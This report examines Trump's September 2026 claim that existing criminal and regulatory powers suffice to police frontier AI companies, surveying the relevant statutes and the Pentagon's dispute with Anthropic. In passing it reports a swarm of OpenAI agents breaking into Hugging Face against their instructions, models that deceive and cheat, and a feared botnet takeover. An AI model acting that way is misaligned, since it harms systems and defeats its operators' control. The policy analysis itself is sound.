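# Trump's claim of September 2026 that existing powers suffice to police AI companies

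## What Trump said in September 2026 and what he was answering

On Monday 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected calls for new safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) companies. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. As a claim about American law, this means that prosecutors and federal agencies can already police these companies. It also implies that Congress does not need to give them more powers.

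The companies in question build frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The three most relevant developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Trump was answering statements from the week before his posts. Researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies had agreed with Amodei. News that the three developers were planning an industry standards body did not prompt the posts, because OpenAI first confirmed on 15 September, the day after them, that it was working with the other two on AI safety and on such a body.

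### The warnings from inside Anthropic

Unease at the top of the industry was public by early September. In *Pacing consensus*, a blog post of 6 September, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI models pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had a shared set of safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

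Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, went much further on Tuesday 8 September. He resigned, announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. He had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and "gambling with our lives".

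*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under. He did not call it fake, so his case was narrower than the headlines. He argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He added that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop this class of technology. That last point, about public authority, bears most directly on what Trump said six days later.

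News reports differ on how many people gave the warning. Reuters mentioned two unnamed Anthropic researchers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, counted three and quoted each of them: Coxon; Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team; and Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI models. Only Coxon resigned. Hubinger and Marks still worked there and were replying to his posts. Reuters probably meant Coxon and Hubinger, since those two drew most of the coverage.

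Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marks added that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. VandeHei and Allen urged readers to take the warnings seriously, but also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". They also reported a more cynical reading, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the dominant companies. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Coxon had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested, and so had nothing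 to gain from a higher valuation. This is better evidence against a financial motive for Coxon than for the company. It also means that Coxon, whom headlines presented as an Anthropic insider, had done most of his work at OpenAI.

Support also came from outside the two companies. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That goes further than VandeHei and Allen, who had said the day before that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. A senior Pentagon official, however, dismissed the whole thing as a doom loop. Constantin cites a Bloomberg count that put Coxon's post at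 more than 150 million views by 10 September.

### Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier"

On Saturday 12 September the chief executive took up the staff's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for saying so now.

One was the speed of AI progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought that, if left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models.

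The other reason was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Amodei granted that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But Amodei, who has a view of unreleased models, feared that within 6 to 12 months a much more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei also warned against treating the break-in as one company's failure, since similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

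Pacing, as the essay defines it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting model training or technical progress. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on that work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The argument depends on companies spending the time on alignment, which Amodei conceded when he warned that pacing must not become "an empty exercise".

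The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei named METR, a research group that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as the kind of body that could do this, and pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside the firms. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
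2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complies.

Each step involves government. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The second step needs government support because some useful forms of coordination are, in the essay's words, "legally challenging". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including a pact to slow down a product. The third step is diplomacy, which companies cannot conduct. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also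 asked Washington not to let China buy powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to act more firmly against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad.

In September, Trump was answering a programme that had not been drafted as a bill and whose legal details were still to come. Anthropic had already released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, alongside an earlier essay by Amodei on AI policy. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

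### Altman, Musk and Microsoft respond

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay over the weekend. He wrote that slowing down would be well worth it and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, whose companies also develop frontier models, responded favourably. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a hostile account of the essay, Trent (2026) writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours. On the Monday, Microsoft published its own code of conduct, meant to ensure that humans control AI.

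These endorsements differed. The Associated Press (AP) said Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted greater government oversight of AI. But in the post AP quoted, Altman said government help was needed for "international coordination", the third of Amodei's steps and the only one that puts no new duty on OpenAI. Microsoft's code was voluntary. Of the four responses, only Amodei's essay plainly asked governments to impose binding domestic rules on the companies.

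### The posts of 14 September

On Sunday 13 September, Trump told reporters in Ireland that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. His posts followed on Monday, and Reuters reported the first of them that morning. In these he made the claim about criminal and regulatory power and wrote that AI's "only control or 'guardrails'" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He said the administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and gave the example of Amodei, who he said was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

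By 12:22 p.m., AP had reported a further post in Boak's (2026) *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, which quoted Trump as attributing concerns about AI to America's lead over every other country and adding, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" That story does not use the word "hoax", which features prominently in AP's later version, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). There, Trump calls the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, compares it with warnings about climate change, and asks when "in the History of Business" an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Late in the afternoon, Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) described three posts in quick succession in which Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster".

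The wording of the quotations is reliable. AP and Reuters quote the sentences about the strong president and the conspiracy identically, and *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) gives the "History of Business" question in the same words as AP. The reports give two versions of the "hoax" sentence, but these seem to come from separate posts. Reuters quoted the sentence about criminal and regulatory power, but AP's midday story left it out. That sentence drew less attention than the insults and the capital letters, although it is the only statement in the series that a lawyer could confirm or refute.

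Several separate claims sit together in these posts, and they do not depend on one another.

Trump said that criminal and regulatory power already exists, but in his posts he named no statute or agency. Nor did he say which conduct the powers cover or whether anyone can use them before harm occurs. His claim also leaves part of Amodei's essay unanswered. Amodei asked for a duty to admit outside evaluators and for legal room to agree on a slower pace; he did not complain that prosecutors couldn't reach companies. A power to punish companies does not provide that room, and existing law is part of the obstacle to an agreement between competitors.

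Trump said the administration had already used its tools on Anthropic, but he did not name the measures. AP took him to mean the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a security risk and the government's temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. Both happened, so his claim has some basis. His words "potentially bad" also assert a power to act before any harm occurs, which the people warning about future AI say is missing. Judging whether the government was preventing danger in those two cases or pursuing a quarrel with a supplier requires examining the record of each.

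The claim that a strong president is the only control AI needs is in tension with the first claim. Criminal law works through prosecutors, judges and juries, and regulation through agencies that act within limits set by Congress. If these institutions keep AI companies in check, the president's intelligence is irrelevant. A check that depended on his judgement would last only while he was in office and cover only what interested him. Boak thought the post echoed Trump's 2016 line, "I alone can fix it".

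Trump's claim that the alarm is a hoax is a separate one, and it does not support his claim that existing law is sufficient. If the danger were imaginary, the government would not need tremendous power over it, and the state of the law would be irrelevant. The Hugging Face attack, at least, was real, and the posts offered no evidence of a hoax beyond comparing the alarm to other things Trump has called hoaxes, including climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia.

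The "Golden Goose" remark has a firmer basis. AP noted that data centre construction and the rest of the AI build-out had accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, and that stocks slipped on Monday morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. With midterm elections seven weeks away, Trump had reason to care about this, but many voters opposed new data centres and feared for their jobs. Amodei, however, had proposed improving models more slowly, not ceasing to build them, and had written that progress would "still seem fast".

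### The argument from competition with China

Trump's remark that only China is happy about the alarm summarizes a serious argument. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the Americans lose their lead, and the most powerful AI comes under the control of a government that Washington trusts less than it trusts Anthropic. Trump has long opposed constraints on AI for this reason. In the "History of Business" post, he added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this.

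The argument is strongest against the second of Amodei's steps, which binds only companies in democratic countries. It is weak against the first, because a company can have an evaluator in its office without losing its lead. Amodei anticipated this objection. The essay claimed that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, and it asked for advanced chips to be kept from China because American developers can take longer if Chinese ones lack computing power. That works only if the controls are effective, and Amodei's own request for action against smuggling and remote access suggests that China still gets some chips and computing power.

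The post was wrong at least about Beijing's mood. By the morning Trump posted, China's commerce ministry had attacked the essay in terms that Stan sums up as a "Cold War script". Beijing was never likely to welcome a plan that would deny China chips.

### Vance's "Trojan horse" and the Democrats' reply

Vice President JD Vance made a more careful case the same Monday, speaking to reporters before a flight to Kansas. He said Americans should not "be scared of anything", but that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently while in an arms race with China. He was troubled to see so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

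Vance was describing what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it and the rules then keep newcomers out. The suspicion is reasonable, and critics well outside the administration share it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the call for pacing may be sincere but observed that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Trent complained that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

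Karpf reached the opposite conclusion to Vance. If the companies' motives are mixed, he argued, the industry should not be left to police itself, and regulation has to shape its incentives. Suspicion of Amodei is therefore a reason to have someone else write the rules, not to leave the law as it is. The capture theory also fits the plan's proposed agreements among the leading companies on standards and speed much better than it fits the proposed duty to let outside evaluators watch them train their models.

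Vance's argument is also hard to reconcile with Trump's. Trump said the regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Vance suspected it would benefit them, and the same rule can hardly do both. Trump's condition that the regulation be "strongly implemented" might resolve the conflict, since the executives could want rules that look strict but bind nobody, but the remedy for that would be stronger rules.

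House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, sided with Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. The sharpest Democratic criticism in AP's report came from Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, who said the essay amounted to an admission that the country was "driving down a dark, winding road on wet pavement with the headlights off". He also said Trump had nodded off. Emanuel spoke on Saturday, two days before the posts, so he was criticizing the president's silence and not responding to the claim that the powers already exist.

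On the same day, Trump called the danger a hoax and the vice president said the administration was concerned about it. Trump had also been talking to people on both sides of the question. He had met Altman the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican convention in Dallas, according to a person whom AP did not name. On the Monday he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Trump's record in office was also mixed. He began his second term by revoking President Joe Biden's executive order (a written instruction to federal agencies) on AI oversight. More than 16 months later, in June 2026, he issued a fuller order of his own.

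## What "criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies consists of

Trump named no law in his posts, as carried by KSL and ABC News, and it is unclear whether any official has since listed any. Anyone testing the claim has to work out from existing law which powers it could refer to.

Some of this power clearly exists. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026), published seven weeks before the posts, lists four kinds of investigator already applying existing laws to AI companies: the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and congressional committees. But the last two do not answer to the president. State attorneys general enforce state law, and Trump's Justice Department has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

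### Statutes, orders, rules and promises

People on both sides of this debate use "regulation" for several things that bind companies to very different degrees.

A statute is an act of Congress that can create a duty, make something a crime or give an agency a power. A regulation is a general rule that an agency writes under such a power, usually after a slow process of publishing a draft and inviting comments. An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has granted, but it cannot create new ones, and the next president can revoke it. In an enforcement action, a prosecutor or agency pursues a particular company for breaking an existing law. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise, which nobody can enforce directly, although the FTC may treat a broken public promise as deception.

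According to National Law Review, Trump's order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise criminal cases against individuals who use AI to break into computer systems, damage them or commit other crimes. The order creates no new offence, and it concerns people who misuse AI, whereas Trump claimed power over the companies that build it.

Presidents also put pressure on companies without using any legal power. Stan reported that in one of his 14 September posts, Trump complained that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" and said he wanted the company to change its thinking. He cited no power to make it do so. A company may still give way, especially if it needs permits or contracts.

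No federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers. A statute requires drug companies to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, but no comparable law requires developers to test a frontier model, report the results or hold the model back. Congress is still debating what a national framework should contain, and the White House wants one that burdens companies as little as possible. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that Trump asked Congress for a federal standard on AI oversight in November 2025. He was complaining that the states regulated too much, not asking for stricter rules. But his request implies that federal law lacked a general standard, and ten months later he described existing law as ample.

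### The candidate powers

Without an AI statute, the government must rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. The seven below are the most plausible candidates for what Trump meant.

| Power | Legal source | Who uses it | What it can compel or forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and computer-crime law | Federal fraud statutes; Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Justice Department | Fines or prison for those who commit the crime |
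| Consumer protection | FTC Act, sections 5 and 6(b) | FTC | An end to unfair or deceptive practices; access to company records; through settlements, outside audits and the deletion of models |
| Export controls | Export Administration Regulations | Commerce Department | A licence before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national |
| Procurement exclusion | Procurement Act; federal purchasing rules; supply-chain statutes | Purchasing agencies, including the Pentagon | Safety conditions in federal contracts, or the loss of those contracts |
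| Antitrust | Sherman Act; FTC Act, section 5 | Justice Department and FTC | An end to agreements that restrain competition |
| Defense Production Act | Act of 1950, Titles I, III and VII | President, through Commerce, Defense and other departments | Priority for government orders; reports from companies |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Act of 1977 | President, through Treasury and Commerce | Limits or bans on dealings with foreign parties |

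Most of these powers apply only when a company does something involving other people, such as deceiving a customer, breaking into someone's computer, sending technology abroad, selling to the government or making a pact with a rival, so they don't cover building a model in itself.

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* examined whether the government could oversee frontier AI without new legislation, and its short answer was "no". It defined oversight as a full regime in which the government would track and license both the hardware and the creation of models, and license their release. The survey covered eleven groups of laws and deliberately included long shots, such as the Atomic Energy Act and a programme for controlling dangerous germs.

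The reasons were mostly gaps in coverage. Conditions on federal money bind only companies that take it. Export rules generally do not cover software published for anyone to download. The FTC could demand better safety practices one case at a time, but it protects consumers and has little experience with weapons or national security. Two of the more obscure laws would let the government act in advance by asking a court to forbid conduct that would spread nuclear secrets or help someone make a biological weapon. But to use them against a general-purpose model, the government would have to persuade a judge that the developer either had reason to believe the model would be used to harm the country or was knowingly helping to make a biological weapon.

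The Institute for Law & AI was writing under a different president, and some of its forecasts can now be checked. It expected new uses of export controls soon, and in June 2026 the government applied them to Anthropic's models. It saw little sign that the FTC wanted a larger role in AI safety, but two years later the commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. When the institute answered "no", it was also answering a harder question than the one Trump raised, because a government that cannot license every frontier model may still have tremendous power over the companies. The best place to look for that power is in the two broadest powers in the table, which leave the most to the president's judgement.

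### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry could supply the military. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times to cover many kinds of emergency. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three parts of the Act that remain in force.

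Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Officials rate each such contract DO or DX, and a company must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The main condition is that he "deems" the step necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which gives him wide discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

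Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the country's defence needs. Most recent uses of the Act have been of this kind. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has been paying for projects including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and upgrades to coal-fired power plants. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to subsidise the industries they favour. Title III would be a weak check on an AI company, because a rich company could decline any subsidy to which the government attached safety conditions.

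Two powers in Title VII matter more for AI. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Section 708 allows him to approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust lawsuits and prosecutions.

#### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden used the Act on AI developers in October 2023. Section 4.2 of his executive order told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model that could also endanger national security. Each company had to tell the government about:

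- the training of the model and the security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

The order did not specify which part of the Defense Production Act it relied on, but its wording and later statements by the Commerce Department suggested it was section 705. The department had begun demanding the reports by 29 January 2024. It had published no further details of what it required when the Institute for Law & AI completed its survey.

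Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether this was legal. They argued that the Act was meant to promote production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI thought both arguments doubtful, but agreed that the order went beyond past practice. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the ordinary surveys, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on American business owners and workers. When the institute wrote, nobody had challenged the reporting duty in court.

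When Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term, he withdrew the instruction to collect these reports but left section 705 in force, since he had no power to repeal it. The survival of section 705 supports his claim, because he could have issued a similar demand on the day he made the claim. The revocation also counts against him as a guardian, because it ended a working use of the power he later boasted about.

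#### Approving a slowdown

Section 708 is the part of the Act most relevant to Amodei's proposed agreement between developers, which faces an obstacle in antitrust law. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI suggested that a president could use the section for almost the same purpose. The institute's examples included shared safety standards, joint research and an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs.

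Trump therefore had a lawful way to remove at least part of the obstacle without waiting for Congress, but using it would have meant approving the kind of slowdown he was denouncing. Section 708 also would not have compelled anyone to sign, so a developer that preferred to race could have refused.

#### Could the Act stop a training run?

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that they might invoke the act to use the company's software whether or not Anthropic agreed.

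The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He concluded that whether the Act applied depended on what the government was demanding, and that ambiguities in the statute helped each side in places. An order to supply the existing model on different terms looks fairly like the orders that Title I was written for. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards looks more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. The courts never had to decide, and Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

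That threat was an attempt to get more out of an AI company, with fewer restrictions. Using the Act to stop a company from training a model would serve the opposite purpose. The Institute for Law & AI described two ways to attempt this under Title I. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that failed them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. The rating system creates a third possibility, in which the government places a DX order for so much of a company's computing power that little remains for training.

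Guidance from the committee that coordinates the use of Title I gives some support for reading it this broadly. It says officials may invoke Title I to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, all of which concern people who worry about frontier models. But the precedents are narrower. As of 2024, no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies made. The institute called the use of Title I to license AI development unprecedentedly aggressive and thought it unlikely. A company challenging such an order could simply argue that the government did not need the chips or computing time and was using a law about supply to impose a ban.

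Congress may narrow the power further. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present the president can issue them based on his own judgement about national defence.

Most of the Act is also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that all but a few provisions have always needed periodic renewal. Congress had previously extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft of a stopgap funding law, moved that date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law took effect on 2 September. So when Trump wrote that the government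 already had tremendous power, most of the Act, one of the broadest of those powers, had less than three months left unless Congress renewed it.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the legal basis for most American sanctions. By the time of the 2024 survey, presidents had declared 71 national emergencies under the modern procedure, 65 of them relying mainly or entirely on this law.

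To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president must first declare a national emergency. The threat must be to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national. The Act exempts personal communications and "informational materials". The second exemption could matter a great deal for AI, because in 2024 the Institute for Law & AI thought it unclear whether sending a model's weights abroad counted as sending information.

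Biden's 2023 order also relied on this Act, for a purpose other than the reporting duty. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, check the identity of their foreign customers and report any foreign deal that might lead to the training of a model capable of malicious cyber activity. The legal basis was an emergency declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, which caused much less controversy than the demand for reports from American developers.

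The Institute for Law & AI suggested that a president might go further and require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or require foreign developers to follow safety rules before selling in the United States. The first requirement would be a serious threat to a company with customers around the world, and the company might accept the evaluation to keep its foreign customers.

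The Act is poorly suited to controlling a training run. If an American company trains a model in its own data centre, with chips it already owns, there may be no transaction with a foreign party for the president to prohibit. He could instead cut off the company's foreign investors, customers and suppliers, which large developers tend to have, and this might deprive it of money or chips. But that would restrict the company's trade without directly restricting the model. He would also have to explain how an American model misbehaving at home amounted to an emergency from abroad. The Act would more easily cover the threat of Chinese hackers stealing the model than the danger from the model itself.

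Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might give a president direct power over the computers that run AI. In a war or a proclaimed emergency, it allows the president to close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The Institute for Law & AI thought the definition of these devices could arguably include most of the computers in a data centre, but noted that nobody had ever used the provision and doubted that anyone would use it to oversee AI.

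### Four questions to ask of any power

"Do existing powers suffice?" is too vague to answer for all of these laws together. It becomes manageable if one asks four questions about each power:

1. Does it reach the conduct? A law about exports has no purchase on a model that never leaves the building.
2. Can officials use it before anyone is hurt? A prosecution after a catastrophe may be just, but it comes too late for the victims, and possibly for the prosecutors.
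3. Who decides, and who can review the decision? The same power is safer in some hands than in others, and a company needs somewhere to go if an official uses it out of spite.
4. Has anyone used it? An untried power may fail in court, and a company that expects it to fail has less reason to be careful.

A hypothetical company, Northgate, trains a model that is very good at finding ways into the control systems of power stations. It uses its own American data centre and chips it already owns. It has no federal contracts or foreign staff and sells nothing yet. It keeps the model for its own research and tells nobody about it.

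Hardly any of the powers in the table reach this conduct. Northgate has not broken into a computer or lied to an investor. No consumer has bought the model or read a claim about it. The model has not gone abroad, there is no contract to cancel, and Northgate has made no agreement with a competitor. The emergency powers Act requires a foreign party, and none is involved. The FTC could use section 6(b) to demand information about the company's practices without accusing it of anything. The only other serious candidate is the Defense Production Act. The government could use section 705 to make Northgate report on the model and might, on an ambitious reading of Title I, be able to interrupt its work.

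Officials can use all of these powers before any harm occurs, but only if somebody in government knows there is something to ask about. Under Biden's order, a developer in Northgate's position would have had a duty to report without waiting for a subpoena, provided its model met the order's definition. Staying silent would have been a breach, which an employee who knew about the model could have reported. Without a standing duty to report, Northgate can lawfully stay silent until an official happens to send it a demand.

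The president or the Commerce Department would decide whether to send one. Northgate could contest it in court, but a judge would have to consider that the statute leaves much to what the president deems necessary. A decision not to send one would be harder to review, because nobody outside the administration could use section 705 in its place and the public would not know that the administration had made a choice.

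The government used the Act to collect reports from AI developers for about a year, until Trump took office. It has never used Title I to stop a company from developing a model. If an official did learn of Northgate's model and wanted the work to stop, a phone call asking the company to stop might be the quickest way.

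## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used the government's power as a customer against Anthropic by designating the company a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it can shut the supplier out of government contracts. The designation is one of the two measures behind Trump's later statement, reported by Boak, that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other, and part of it is still in force.

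### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

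In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to stay within the law would not have limited it much. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

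Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Lin later pointed out that the two threats conflict, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

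Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, but did not name an offence.

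A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from buying a Claude subscription for its accountants. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That week, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

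OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, dates OpenAI's contract for classified systems to the day after the action against Anthropic. It asserts that OpenAI took note of what had happened to a company that tried to negotiate. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to take work that a rival had just lost.

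### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth relied on two similar laws whose differences mattered in court. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a global supply chain had left military computers open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the government.

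| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Nature of the risk | Sabotage, a malicious unwanted function, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, a malicious unwanted function, theft of data, or other manipulation of an information-technology product |
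| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
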